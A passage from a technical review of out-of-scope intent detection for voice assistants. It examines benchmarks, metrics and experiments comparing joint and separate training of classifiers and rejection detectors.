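| Confidence threshold | None | 96.2% | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Separate detector, fewer in-scope queries | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Separate detector, Wikipedia sentences added | 250 and 14,750 from Wikipedia | 96.0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |

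At a FAR of 5%, a system would wrongly accept 50 of the 1,000 test queries. BERT wrongly accepted between 408 and 597. Rasa, an assistant-building toolkit, had the highest recall of any system, 66.0%, with a reject class and 250 examples. That is still a FAR of 34%, and Rasa's in-scope accuracy was only 90.9%.

The training data biased BERT against rejecting queries, so these figures don't show that it was unable to recognise the out-of-scope queries it missed. With 100 out-of-scope examples, the odds of a training query being out of scope were 1 to 150, compared with 1 to 4.5 in the test set. The training odds were therefore 33 times too low for the test, or 13 times too low with 250 examples. Going from 100 to 250 examples lowered BERT's FAR by 19 points and its in-scope accuracy by only 0.2. Halving the in-scope training data also raised the recall of all seven classifiers with a reject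 class, though for some of them only slightly. The Alexa training data had the opposite bias, towards rejecting queries.

The threshold was similarly biased towards acceptance. Larson and colleagues chose the value with the best validation score across all intents, counting "out of scope" as one more intent. Only 100 of the 3,100 validation queries were out of scope, so detecting them added little to the score. Results also varied widely with the training data. With a threshold, Rasa's out-of-scope recall was 31% on the full dataset, 1% with half the in-scope training data and zero when some intents had fewer examples than others.

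The experiment gives some support to training classification and rejection together. Given the same 250 out-of-scope examples, all seven classifiers were more accurate on in-scope queries with a reject class than with either version of the separate detector. For three of the seven, however, at least one version of the separate detector caught more out-of-scope queries. The separate detectors also trained on a different mix of data, so part of the reject class's advantage may come from having all 15,000 in-scope queries and no Wikipedia sentences.

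### Withholding intents

An easier way to test rejection is to take a dataset in which every query has an intent, leave some intents or a whole domain out of training, and treat the omitted queries as unknown in the test.

In an early study, *Detecting Out-Of-Domain Utterances Addressed to a Virtual Personal Assistant* (2014), Tur, Deoras and Hakkani-Tür tried to detect "orphans", requests intended for Microsoft's assistant Cortana that none of its domains covered. Cortana passed anything its domains rejected to web search, which is little use for a request such as "tivo the yankees game tonight". The researchers had about 20,000 utterances from each of seven domains. They left out each domain in turn, trained a classifier to tell utterances in the other six from 100,000 web searches, and tested whether it recognised utterances from the missing domain as requests to the assistant.

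The classifier recognised utterances from the missing domain mostly by their form. About 31% of the assistant utterances began with a verb in its base form, such as "play", compared with 3% of the web searches. A classifier that used only words and phrases recognised 81% of the utterances from the missing domain, one that used the structure of each sentence's meaning recognised 90%, and one that used all the features recognised 100%.

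Perfect recall means little unless we know how many web searches the classifier also labeled as assistant requests. Checking all 100,000 searches by hand was impractical, so Tur and colleagues checked the 100 that each classifier rated most likely to be meant for an assistant. For the classifier that used all the features, 18 of the 100 were orphans and 52 belonged to domains that Cortana already covered. For the one that used only words and phrases, none were orphans. The study doesn't provide a FAR in the sense used here, because it assumes that the covered domains have already rejected every utterance the classifier receives.

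More recent studies withhold individual intents. In *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) randomly choose 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known and remove the rest from the training and validation data. They average the results over five random choices. The usual datasets are CLINC150, BANKING77 and StackOverflow, a set of 20,000 titles of programming questions on 20 topics.

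This design is a reasonable stand-in for a gap in a product or a function that the developer will add later. Withheld intents that closely resemble known ones also provide near-scope utterances, so nobody has to write them. But every withheld query is a complete request that fits some intent, so the test contains no abandoned sentences, background speech or garbled transcripts. A low FAR on this test is not evidence that an assistant would reject such input.

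Larson and colleagues object that withheld classes form a few coherent groups that differ substantially from the known ones, whereas real users ask for all sorts of things. Withheld classes form a few coherent groups in any test of this kind, but how much they differ from the known ones depends on what the researchers withhold. A withheld domain may be quite unlike the others, while a banking intent chosen at random from 77 probably resembles some of those that remain. Two studies with the same design can therefore differ a lot in difficulty.

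### How the threshold changes the ranking

Many papers compare detectors by AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, tested how detectors perform when a developer has to choose a threshold. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on seven datasets and scored utterances by highest softmax probability, energy (a score calculated from the raw outputs), Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity to known utterances. For each score, they chose the threshold that maximised the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall.

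They did this in two ways. In the first, they used the same in-scope validation utterances to tune the classifier and choose the threshold, which they describe as the practice in earlier research. In the second, they reserved a third of those utterances for choosing the threshold. The results on the CLINC150 test set follow. The AUROC figures are from the first setup and differed by at most 0.2 points in the second.

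| Score | AUROC | Accuracy, shared validation data | Accuracy, reserved validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 96.5% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| Energy | 97.0% | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| Cosine similarity | 97.4% | 52.3% | 91.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.6% | 83.7% | 92.1% |

The two scores with the highest AUROC had the lowest accuracy with shared data, but Mahalanobis distance was the most accurate with reserved data. The effect was larger on BANKING77 with 75% of the intents known, where the accuracy of Mahalanobis distance rose from 44.3% to 83.7% and the accuracy of softmax probability fell from 82.2% to 81.6%.

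Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier had overfitted to the validation utterances during tuning. For cosine similarity there is a simpler explanation. Their score is an utterance's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the validation set. If the same utterances also set the threshold, each one is its own nearest neighbour, with a similarity of 1. That would explain why this detector had an AUROC of exactly 100% on the validation data of all seven datasets. A threshold chosen that way can be so strict that it rejects many new in-scope requests.

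The choice also affects comparisons with other kinds of method. Adaptive decision boundary (ADB) learns a sphere around each known intent and rejects anything outside them, so it needs no separate threshold. With RoBERTa, it reached 92.0% on CLINC150. Mahalanobis distance scores 8 points lower with shared data and about the same with reserved data. On a test of credit-card queries that included near-scope ones, Mahalanobis distance with reserved data scored 93.7%, compared with 87.2% for the better of two versions of ADB. But its threshold also relied on out-of-scope validation queries, which ADB doesn't use.

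### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In-scope classification on these datasets leaves little room for improvement. Song, Naseem and Yuan (2026), in *DeepOpen*, report 98.0% accuracy on CLINC150's 150 intents and 94.1% on BANKING77, both without out-of-scope queries. They chose the BANKING77 result as the best of three runs after seeing the test scores, but the average was 94.0%.

*DROID*, by Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), feeds each utterance through two pretrained encoders with fixed parameters and trains a small network with a reject class on their outputs. In place of real out-of-scope requests, the training examples for that class are half questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and half artificial points made by blending the representations of two utterances with different intents. The system also rejects an utterance if no known intent reaches a probability of 70%.

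The separate detector in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* divides each intent's training utterances into two clusters, draws a boundary around each cluster and rejects anything outside every boundary. The table compares its F1 scores with ADB's, both for known intents (averaged over those intents) and for out-of-scope utterances.

| Dataset | Known intents | DROID, known / out of scope | Multi-cluster, known / out of scope | ADB, known / out of scope |
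|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 25% | 94.0 / 98.6 | 71.8 / 95.0 | 77.9 / 92.4 |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 93.2 / 92.5 | 66.3 / 87.1 | 89.0 / 84.9 |
| BANKING77 | 25% | 85.0 / 96.6 | 75.8 / 94.0 | 70.9 / 85.1 |
| BANKING77 | 75% | 89.1 / 91.2 | 70.3 / 86.5 | 86.4 / 67.3 |
| StackOverflow | 25% | 87.7 / 97.2 | 73.6 / 94.5 | 77.6 / 91.0 |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 87.8 / 90.1 | 80.2 / 75.6 | 86.9 / 74.1 |

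The multi-cluster paper claims the best out-of-scope detection among the methods it compares, which don't include DROID. On CLINC150 with 75% of the intents known, its method scores about 2 points higher than ADB on out-of-scope F1 but almost 23 points lower on F1 for known intents. Its overall accuracy is also lower, at 79.8% compared with 87.0% for ADB. The paper suggests using a better intent classifier, but this would not help with in-scope requests that the detector has already rejected.

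Removing the multi-cluster method's separate detector and letting the next component handle rejection lowered out-of-scope F1 on CLINC150, with 25% of the intents known, from 95.0 to 76.9. That change also replaced the encoder and the rejection rule. Keeping the detector but changing its encoder lowered the score from 95.0 to 91.0. DROID, which learns rejection and intent classification together in one small network, scored higher than the multi-cluster method throughout the table, but the two also differ in their encoders and training examples, so neither comparison isolates the effect of joint training.

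Both systems also had some help setting their thresholds. The multi-cluster method used out-of-scope samples to set the width of its boundaries. Rashwan and colleagues write in one place that they used only in-scope validation data, but in another that the validation set included 221 out-of-scope examples. Zou and colleagues avoid a hand-tuned threshold by learning an ellipsoid around each intent, which expands to include known utterances and shrinks away from artificial out-of-scope points.

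### What the F1 scores hide

Neither DROID nor the multi-cluster paper reports a FAR at a stated in-scope accuracy, and one can't be calculated from their F1 scores. DROID's out-of-scope F1 of 92.5 on CLINC150, for example, would fit either a FAR of 2% with a false rejection rate (FRR) of about 10%, or a FAR of 10% with an FRR of about 3%. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) is more useful here because it reports in-scope accuracy together with out-of-scope recall and precision.

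The high share of unknown queries in these tests also raises the out-of-scope scores. With 25% of CLINC150's intents known, DROID's test set has 1,140 in-scope queries and 4,560 out-of-scope ones, making it 80% out of scope, compared with 16% and 25% for the two Alexa test sets. A system that refused every query in DROID's test set would have an out-of-scope F1 of 89. On BANKING77, with 25% of the intents known and no added queries, the same system would score 86, slightly more than ADB's 85. Its F1 on known intents would be zero, so the two scores need to be read together.

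The known F1 is harder to interpret because it also falls when the system assigns unknown queries to known intents. In the CLINC150 test with 25% of intents known, at a FAR of 5%, the system would assign 228 unknown queries to known intents, compared with the 1,140 queries that belong there.

Scores for out-of-scope detection generally fall as the proportion of known intents rises. The multi-cluster paper attributes this to more overlap in meaning between known and unknown queries. That is probably part of the reason, but the change in proportions would lower the scores even if error rates stayed constant. In DROID's CLINC150 test, a system with a FAR of 6% and an FRR of 5% would have an out-of-scope F1 of about 96 when 25% of intents are known, and about 93 when 75% are known.

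DROID's lead on BANKING77 and StackOverflow may partly come from an easier test. Rashwan and colleagues add CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to both test sets. Most of these queries have nothing to do with banking or programming, so they should be easier to reject than queries from a withheld intent. The multi-cluster paper mentions no such addition, yet the two papers' scores for ADB are identical to two decimal places. At least one of the new methods therefore seems to have been evaluated on a different test set from the one used for ADB. Rashwan and colleagues' results table also appears to contain a copying error, because the six softmax threshold scores for StackOverflow are the same as those for CLINC150.

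One of DROID's encoders had also been trained on CLINC150 text. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the system, in which this encoder was adapted to the dataset without using the labels. If that text included the withheld intents, the supposedly unknown queries were not entirely new to the encoder. In a test on BANKING77 with 25% of the intents known, replacing the adapted encoder with a generic version lowered the known F1 from 90.8 to 65.6 and the out-of-scope F1 from 95.6 to 89.8. Rashwan and colleagues conclude that adaptation is essential. But the test set also contained those 1,200 CLINC150 queries, so some of the gain may come from the encoder's earlier training on text in the same style.

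### Wrong labels and written text

Some of CLINC150's labels are wrong. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), whose language-model classifier accepted 10.9% of the out-of-scope test queries, examined cases where it disagreed with the dataset. "Give me the weather forecast for today" is labeled out of scope, although CLINC150 has a weather intent. Five requests to change the name on a credit card account are labeled as PIN changes, and three about a lost school report card are labeled as lost bank cards. These are only examples, so the total number of errors is unknown. With 1,000 out-of-scope test queries, each wrong label can shift the FAR by 0.1 percentage points. That hardly matters for a system that accepts 400 of them, but a system with a 1% target can accept only ten.

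A bigger problem with BANKING77 is that many of its labels may be wrong. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, used two automatic methods to flag suspicious labels on 1,428 of the 10,003 training utterances, or 14%. For instance, "how many days processing new card?" has the label for a contactless payment that doesn't work. When they removed the flagged utterances, a simple classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. Some of that gain probably came from an easier test, because they removed the same utterances from the data used for scoring. They also hadn't checked the flagged labels by hand. Song and colleagues' accuracy of 94% suggests either that the test labels are better than the 14% figure implies or that many of the apparent errors follow patterns a model can learn.

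Overlapping labels are especially a problem when researchers withhold intents. BANKING77 has one intent for a card's arrival and another for its estimated delivery time, and both include queries asking how long a new card will take to arrive. If the researchers withhold one intent and the system assigns its queries to the other, the test counts them as false acceptances, even though the customer might get a good answer.

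None of the three datasets contains speech. Workers wrote CLINC150's queries, BANKING77 consists of written customer-service questions, and StackOverflow's titles are not requests to an assistant. Testing a detector on them therefore doesn't show how it handles speech recognition errors or sentences that speakers abandon halfway. Mixing datasets can also introduce clues that no voice assistant would have. Larson and colleagues converted every CLINC150 query to lower case and removed the final punctuation, while many BANKING77 queries still have capitals and question marks. When CLINC150 queries serve as the unknown requests in a BANKING77 test, a detector may spot some of them by the missing question mark.

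## Experiments that compare shared with separate training

A fair test of joint training compares one shared network with two separate networks, using the same examples, architecture and rejection rule. The Alexa experiment and the CLINC150 comparison of a reject class with a separate detector each changed several of these at once. Bitterwolf and colleagues kept all three the same, but their inputs were small photographs. The studies of utterances measure the effects of other factors, such as the outlier examples or an added training objective.

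### One network or two

Bitterwolf and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes, each with 50,000 training images. As training outliers, they used almost nine million photographs from the broad OpenImages collection, shrunk to the same size.

In the separate version, one network learned to classify the CIFAR images and a second learned to tell them from the outliers. In the shared version, a single network did both, with one output for each class and an extra output, the rejection head, for "known or outside". The two tasks had separate losses and affected each other only through the layers below the outputs. The rejection head's loss had full weight, whereas Kim and Kim gave theirs a weight of at most 0.05.

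All the networks had the same design and trained for 100 epochs on the same schedule. The separate version had about twice as many parameters in total, so the shared version had no size advantage. The researchers tested the networks on images from collections outside the training data, including house numbers, classrooms, celebrity faces and artificial noise.

### Two outputs that estimate the same probability

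The head estimates p(i|x), the probability that an image x is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same source as the known classes. The classifier estimates p(k|x, i), the probability of class k if the image is in-distribution. A reject class combines the two in one softmax. With unlimited data and the lowest possible loss, a classifier with a reject class gives class k a probability of

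p(i|x) · p(k|x, i)

and gives the reject class the remainder, 1 − p(i|x).

The earlier request has a 10% chance of being in scope and, if it is, a 94% chance of belonging to the music intent. An ideal rejection head would output 10%, and the classifier beside it would output 94% for music. An ideal classifier with a reject class would output 90% for rejection and 9.4% for music. Either pair of numbers determines the other, so a head and a reject class can differ in practice only in how well a real network learns the probabilities.

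A developer can reject requests based on p(i|x) alone or on the combined score, which is p(i|x) multiplied by the highest class probability. With a reject class, the combined score is the highest probability of any supported class, so rejecting on it is the same as using the usual confidence threshold. It therefore gives "play Frozen" a lower score because the request could mean music or video. However, the combined score depends less on the training outliers than p(i|x) does, because one of its two factors comes from the classifier.

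A third score is (highest class probability − 1/K) · p(i|x) + 1/K, where K is the number of classes. It comes from training a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes on outliers. It usually ranks images almost exactly as the combined score does, but Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case where it fails. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of one-euro coins by country, with poker chips as outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a picture of that side gets a probability of 1/K for each country. The third score is then 1/K, whatever probability the head assigns to the picture showing a coin, and a poker chip gets the same score. The combined score still separates them because it is close to zero for the chip.

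### What sharing improved

The table gives the false acceptance rate (FAR) at the threshold that rejects 5% of known images, averaged over the test collections. The combined results use the third score, which differed from the simple product by less than 0.1 points in the shared networks.

| Known images | Score | Separate networks | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Detector alone | 23.5% | 19.6% |
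| CIFAR-10 | Detector and classifier combined | 21.4% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Detector alone | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Detector and classifier combined | 41.9% | 33.1% |

Sharing lowered the rate in every row, though the 0.6-point difference in the third row may be due to chance. The shared network in that row averaged 32.2% over five runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but the paper reports only one run for the separate networks. The other three differences are at least six times the standard deviation of the shared networks' results.

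The results differ greatly between kinds of outside image, which the averages don't show. These are the combined results for the collections on which at least one version made errors.

| Outside images | CIFAR-10, separate | CIFAR-10, shared | CIFAR-100, separate | CIFAR-100, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 13.2% | 9.0% | 69.4% | 37.6% |
| Smoothed noise | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.4% | 1.1% |
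| Celebrity faces | 26.9% | 1.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| The other CIFAR collection | 60.0% | 58.7% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Tiny Images | 49.8% | 42.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |

Images of faces account for two-thirds of the improvement on CIFAR-10, while images of house numbers and smoothed noise account for all of it on CIFAR-100. The last two rows are the closest match to near-scope requests, because both CIFAR collections came from Tiny Images and show similar kinds of object. In those rows, shared training helped somewhat with 10 classes and not at all with 100.

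Bitterwolf and colleagues also combined the shared network's detector with the separately trained classifier. The FAR was 16.0% on CIFAR-10 and 33.4% on CIFAR-100, practically the same as for the fully shared system. This result, which they call a curiosity, shows that the detector benefits from learning to classify and keeps that benefit when paired with a separate classifier. The maker of an assistant could therefore leave a working intent classifier untouched and add a separate detector that was also trained to classify the intents. This would take more computation than a single shared network, but the change wouldn't send any supported request to a different intent.

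Sharing helped classification much less. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, to 95.3%, and by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100, to 77.4%. Even these gains are doubtful, because the shared network averaged 95.2% and 77.1% over five runs, almost the same as the separate classifiers.

The gain was clearer on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad animal classes, with the rest of ImageNet as outliers. Accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.6%, though this was again a single run. Training the CIFAR networks with images of house numbers as outliers did not improve accuracy. Outliers seem to help a classifier only if they contain features useful for telling the known classes apart.

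### A reject class or a rejection head

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared shared and separate training in five settings, each with a different combination of known images and training outliers. The figures are false acceptance rates at a false rejection rate of 5%, averaged over the five settings.

| Score | Reject class | Rejection head |
|---|---|---|
| p(i\|x) alone | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| Combined score | 19.6% | 18.4% |

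The two methods differ by 0.4 points in the first row and 1.2 in the second, and neither was consistently better. Over the five runs on CIFAR-100, for example, the reject class did better with p(i|x) alone (31.1% against 32.2%) but worse with the combined score (35.5% against 33.1%). A plain classifier with a confidence threshold and no outlier training averaged 60.8% over the same five settings, so training on outliers mattered far more than the form of the output.

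One practical advantage of a rejection head is that it can train on inputs that are known to be in-distribution but have no class label. A reject class can't use these inputs directly. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images had labels, a shared network with a head used the other nine-tenths to train the head and classified 86.7% of test images correctly. A network trained for low confidence on outliers used only the labelled tenth and reached 72.5%. The first network had ten times as many in-distribution training images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. The result does suggest that a voice assistant could train a head on the many logged requests that are evidently in scope but have no annotated intent.

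### When the outliers differ from those in training

The choice of score matters most when the test outliers differ from the training outliers. With OpenImages as the training outliers, the shared CIFAR-100 network accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images using the head alone and 83% using the combined score. But it accepted only 11% of house-number images using the head alone, compared with 37% using the combined score. The head had learned to recognise images that look nothing like CIFAR, and adding the classifier's uncertainty helped detect some of those that do.

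Bitterwolf and colleagues then trained with house numbers as the only outliers. The shared CIFAR-10 head rejected every house number in the test set but accepted 73% of other outside images, more than the roughly two-thirds that a plain classifier accepts. Using the combined score lowered that acceptance rate to 46% on CIFAR-10, and from 82% to 79% on CIFAR-100.

The one exception was the CIFAR-10 network with a reject class, where the combined score raised the FAR from 54% to 63%, although AUROC still improved from 0.84 to 0.90. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the combined score as the safest choice when a developer doesn't know which outliers to expect, as is the case for most voice assistants. The argument for it is weaker if the training outliers come from the same logs as future requests, as in the Alexa experiment.

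### A learned head or a better classifier

A jointly trained system may reject better because its rejection head is accurate, or because training the head has improved the classifier. Researchers have examined this question most directly in selective classification, the setting of Chow's rule, where a system declines inputs that it would probably get wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) names Geifman and El-Yaniv's *SelectiveNet* (2019) as the first work to change a network's architecture for this purpose. SelectiveNet has a prediction head, a selection head and an auxiliary prediction head on one shared body. It answers only if the selection head's output is above 0.5. The auxiliary head is used only during training, to help the body learn useful features.

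To separate the two explanations, one can train such a network with its selection head, then ignore the head and reject inputs whose highest softmax probability is low. Leo Feng and co-authors did this in *Towards Better Selective Classification* and attributed the gains of such models to the better-trained classifier, not the selection head. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes a network of this kind in its comparison.

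The finding fits the Alexa experiment, where the head seems to have had an effect only during training. But rejecting likely errors is a different task from rejecting unsupported requests. A selective classifier should decline "play Frozen" because it might send the request to the wrong domain. Tests of selective classifiers don't include requests like "play chess with me", which no domain can handle. Training a head on labelled outliers gives it information about such requests that the classifier's confidence lacks.

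Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained three methods on standard image benchmarks, leaving some classes out. They found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting images of the omitted classes. Much of that correlation could reflect how difficult each dataset is, since handwritten digits are easier than photographs for both tasks.

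Vaze and colleagues' other evidence is less open to this objection. Among networks of different designs, all tested on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within a single family of designs, it was at least 0.99 for both. They also improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and other standard techniques, and its detection of new classes improved as well. The improved classifier, using its highest raw score as its measure of confidence, matched or beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. When they gave the same improvements to the leading specialised method, that method's advantage over the ordinary classifier nearly disappeared.

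A comparison of rejection methods should therefore check that the classifiers are equally accurate. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison they were, since accuracy on the CIFAR images hardly changed while rejection improved. The link between accuracy and rejection is less certain for text, because in the banking experiments described earlier, more training data made RoBERTa more confident about near-scope requests.

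### Adding a domain task to an intent classifier

Liu, Li and Meng (2021), in *Hierarchical Modeling for Out-of-Scope Domain and Intent Classification*, trained BERT to predict both the domain and the intent of CLINC150 queries, with an out-of-scope label for each. In the simplest version, the two outputs used the same BERT representation. In another, each output had its own extra layer. In the hierarchical version, the domain layer fed into the intent layer so that the intent classifier could use domain information.

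The table shows the FAR of the intent classifier. In-scope accuracy varied by less than one percentage point within each row.

| Training data | Intent only | Domain added, same representation | Domain added, own layers | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 100 out-of-scope examples | 63.0% | 55.1% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| Half the in-scope examples | 64.3% | 56.6% | 57.9% | 53.6% |
| Uneven number of examples per intent | 57.7% | 58.2% | 52.1% | 53.8% |
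| 250 out-of-scope examples | 46.4% | 36.7% | 34.5% | 38.4% |

The second column of results best isolates the effect of the added task, because that model has no extra layers between BERT and the intent output. The FAR fell by 8 to 10 points on three of the four training sets and rose slightly on the other. There is less support for the hierarchy itself, which did worse than separate layers on two training sets. Reversing its order, so that intent feeds into domain, gave similar results on the standard data (53.2%).

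Liu and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so the size of these differences is uncertain. The experiment also tests the effect of adding a second classification task rather than the effect of joint rejection training, since even the baseline has a reject class on a shared representation. The second task adds new information about which intents belong together. The domain output also gives out-of-scope examples more prominence, since out-of-scope is one of 11 labels there and one of 151 in the intent output.

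Changing the threshold had a larger effect than any of this. When Liu and colleagues also rejected queries whose highest probability was below 0.4, the hierarchical model's FAR on the standard data fell from 51.6% to 23.9%, and its in-scope accuracy fell by about one point. They don't report results at that threshold for the intent-only model, so part of the benefit of the domain task might disappear if both models used a sensible threshold.

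### Synthetic outliers

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, kept the reject class and varied the examples used to train it. They made synthetic outliers from pairs of in-scope utterances with different intents. If h_a and h_b are the representations of the two utterances, the synthetic outlier is

θ · h_a + (1 − θ) · h_b

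where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. The result is a point between two intents and corresponds to no actual sentence. The researchers also used real sentences on unrelated subjects, from a question-answering dataset and from restaurant and film reviews. Each training batch had about four blends and one unrelated sentence for every in-scope utterance. The DROID system later used a similar mixture.

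The test withheld some of CLINC150's intents and added all its out-of-scope queries. The results are averages of ten runs.

| Outliers in training | Accuracy, 25% of intents known | Out-of-scope F1, 25% known | Accuracy, 75% known | Out-of-scope F1, 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | None rejected | 57.4% | None rejected |
| Unrelated sentences | 37.6% | 36.9 | 69.6% | 48.3 |
| Blends | 82.0% | 87.8 | 84.2% | 80.4 |
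| Both | 88.4% | 92.4 | 88.1% | 86.3 |

The first row is a weak baseline because that classifier cannot reject any query. With 25% of the intents known, only 20% of the test queries are in scope, so its 19.8% accuracy means it classified nearly all the in-scope queries correctly. A better baseline is an ordinary classifier followed by a standard outlier-detection algorithm, which reached 76.5% with 25% of the intents known and 86.3% with 75%. The full method scored 12 points higher than this baseline in the first case and 2 points higher in the second.

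Training with unrelated sentences alone helped little. Judging by the scores, the classifier still accepted more than three-quarters of the unknown queries when 25% of the intents were known. A classifier can separate film reviews from requests without learning where the supported intents end, much as the network trained on house numbers learned little about other outliers. Blends are closer to the known intents and force a tighter boundary, but they can also be too close. On BANKING77, accuracy dropped when Zhan and colleagues raised the number of blends per batch from the usual 400 to 5,000, probably because some blends fell among real in-scope utterances.

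Every version in this study used a shared representation, so the results measure the value of outliers, not of sharing. Sharing may still help make the blends useful, because a point between two intents is a plausible outlier only if the representation keeps the intents apart. A detector that had never learned the intents might not keep them apart.

### Extra outputs that never train on outliers

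Shen and colleagues changed only the last layer of an intent classifier and trained the classifier without any out-of-scope examples. Their domain-regularized module outputs a domain score in addition to the usual score for each intent. During training, the module divides every intent score by the domain score before softmax. A second loss raises the domain score, because every training utterance is in scope. At test time, the detector uses only the undivided intent scores.

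They tested the module on CLINC150 with three ways of scoring utterances: the highest softmax probability, the Mahalanobis distance in the last layer, and that distance summed over all the encoder's layers. The table gives the false acceptance rate at a false rejection rate of 5%, averaged over ten runs.

| Encoder | Score | Ordinary last layer | Domain-regularized module |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Softmax probability | 22.0% | 12.9% |
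| BERT | Mahalanobis, last layer | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| BERT | Mahalanobis, all layers | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| RoBERTa | Softmax probability | 22.4% | 11.8% |
| RoBERTa | Mahalanobis, last layer | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| RoBERTa | Mahalanobis, all layers | 9.5% | 7.6% |

The module nearly halved the FAR with softmax probabilities, but barely changed it for BERT with the strongest score. In-scope accuracy rose slightly, from 96.2% to 96.7% with BERT and from 96.8% to 97.2% with RoBERTa.

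The domain score cannot have learned to recognise unsupported requests, because its target was the same for every training example. Shen and colleagues cap the score at 3, and the second loss keeps pushing it up, so for most utterances the module probably just divides the intent scores by 3 during training. The paper doesn't test an ordinary last layer trained with that fixed division, which would be a useful control. Dividing an ordinary layer's scores by 1,000 only at test time lowered RoBERTa's FAR from 22.4% to 15.1%, which suggests that scaling accounts for some of the benefit.

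*A new approach for fine-tuning sentence transformers for intent classification* (Zhang, Norouzian and colleagues, 2024) studies car assistants that handle some requests on a small model in the car and pass the rest to a larger one in the cloud. The small model therefore has to recognise requests it can't handle. The researchers fine-tuned BERT either on intents alone or with an added autoencoder, a small network that compresses each utterance's representation from 768 numbers to 16 and then tries to reconstruct it. They intended the autoencoder to draw the in-scope utterances into a smaller region and leave more room around them. After training, they discarded the autoencoder and the intent output, and used Mahalanobis distance to classify in-scope requests and reject the others.

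The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of rejections that are correct as the system catches more out-of-scope utterances. Higher is better, and the figures after ± show the spread between runs.

| Dataset | Intents alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.916 ± 0.007 | 0.918 ± 0.004 |
| StackOverflow | 0.822 ± 0.053 | 0.849 ± 0.050 |
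| MTOP, requests to an assistant | 0.869 ± 0.018 | 0.899 ± 0.039 |
| Car assistant, private data | 0.954 ± 0.005 | 0.965 ± 0.004 |

Intent accuracy stayed within 0.3 points throughout. The improvement is clearly larger than the spread only on the car data. The out-of-scope examples in that data were mostly text messages, dictated emails, book extracts and tweets, which differ obviously from spoken commands. The proposed explanation has some support, because the in-scope representations became less spread out on StackOverflow and MTOP and barely changed on CLINC150, where detection also barely changed. The autoencoder's loss worked best with a weight of 0.1, and higher weights made the results much worse.

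Neither study used outliers in training, so neither tests joint training of classification and rejection. They show that an extra output can improve rejection by changing the representation or the scale of the scores, even when the model learns nothing about unsupported requests. An improvement after adding a rejection head to an intent classifier therefore does not prove that the head has learned what to reject.

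### From photographs to short requests

No utterance study here repeats Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison, so the evidence that sharing itself helps comes largely from images. That evidence may not fully carry over to intent classifiers, partly because the image networks started from random values. The separate detector learned about images only from labels marking them as known or outside, while the shared one also had class labels, which gave it much more to learn from. A detector built on BERT or RoBERTa is already pretrained on text, so it may gain less from also learning the intents. Kim and Kim's Alexa network is closer to the image experiments because, although its word vectors were pretrained, it learned to process whole utterances from scratch.

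The number of outliers also differs. Bitterwolf and colleagues had almost nine million varied photographs, while CLINC150 offers 100 or 250 out-of-scope queries for training. A separate detector could easily overfit to so few examples, which might make sharing more valuable for text rather than less. We can't tell from the image results which of these two effects is larger.

Shared training gave large gains on faces, house numbers and noise, but a modest benefit or none on the images most similar to the in-distribution ones. In speech, the equivalent of faces, house numbers and noise might be background conversation or garbled transcripts. Shared training could plausibly help an assistant ignore those without helping it recognise requests for functions just outside its label set, which are the hardest for it.

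The warning about superficial clues probably applies to both shared and separate detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that if the known images and the outliers had been resized by different methods, a detector could separate them perfectly in training and fail on every new collection. CLINC150 queries lack question marks, which could have the same effect in a dataset that mixes them with other text. Joint training did not remove this risk in the experiment with house numbers, where the shared head learned its training outliers perfectly but did worse than a plain classifier on other outliers. A developer who adds tweets or film reviews as out-of-scope examples should therefore test the detector on unsupported requests from real users, whether or not it shares a network with the classifier.

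## What logs and tests of deployed assistants show

A health smartwatch used in German-speaking countries rejected 6 to 7% of requests. Schneider and colleagues studied six months of these rejections, from more than 500 users who were mostly between 60 and 90 years old. Few of the rejected utterances resembled the polite, well-formed but unsupported requests in CLINC150.

### Six months of rejections

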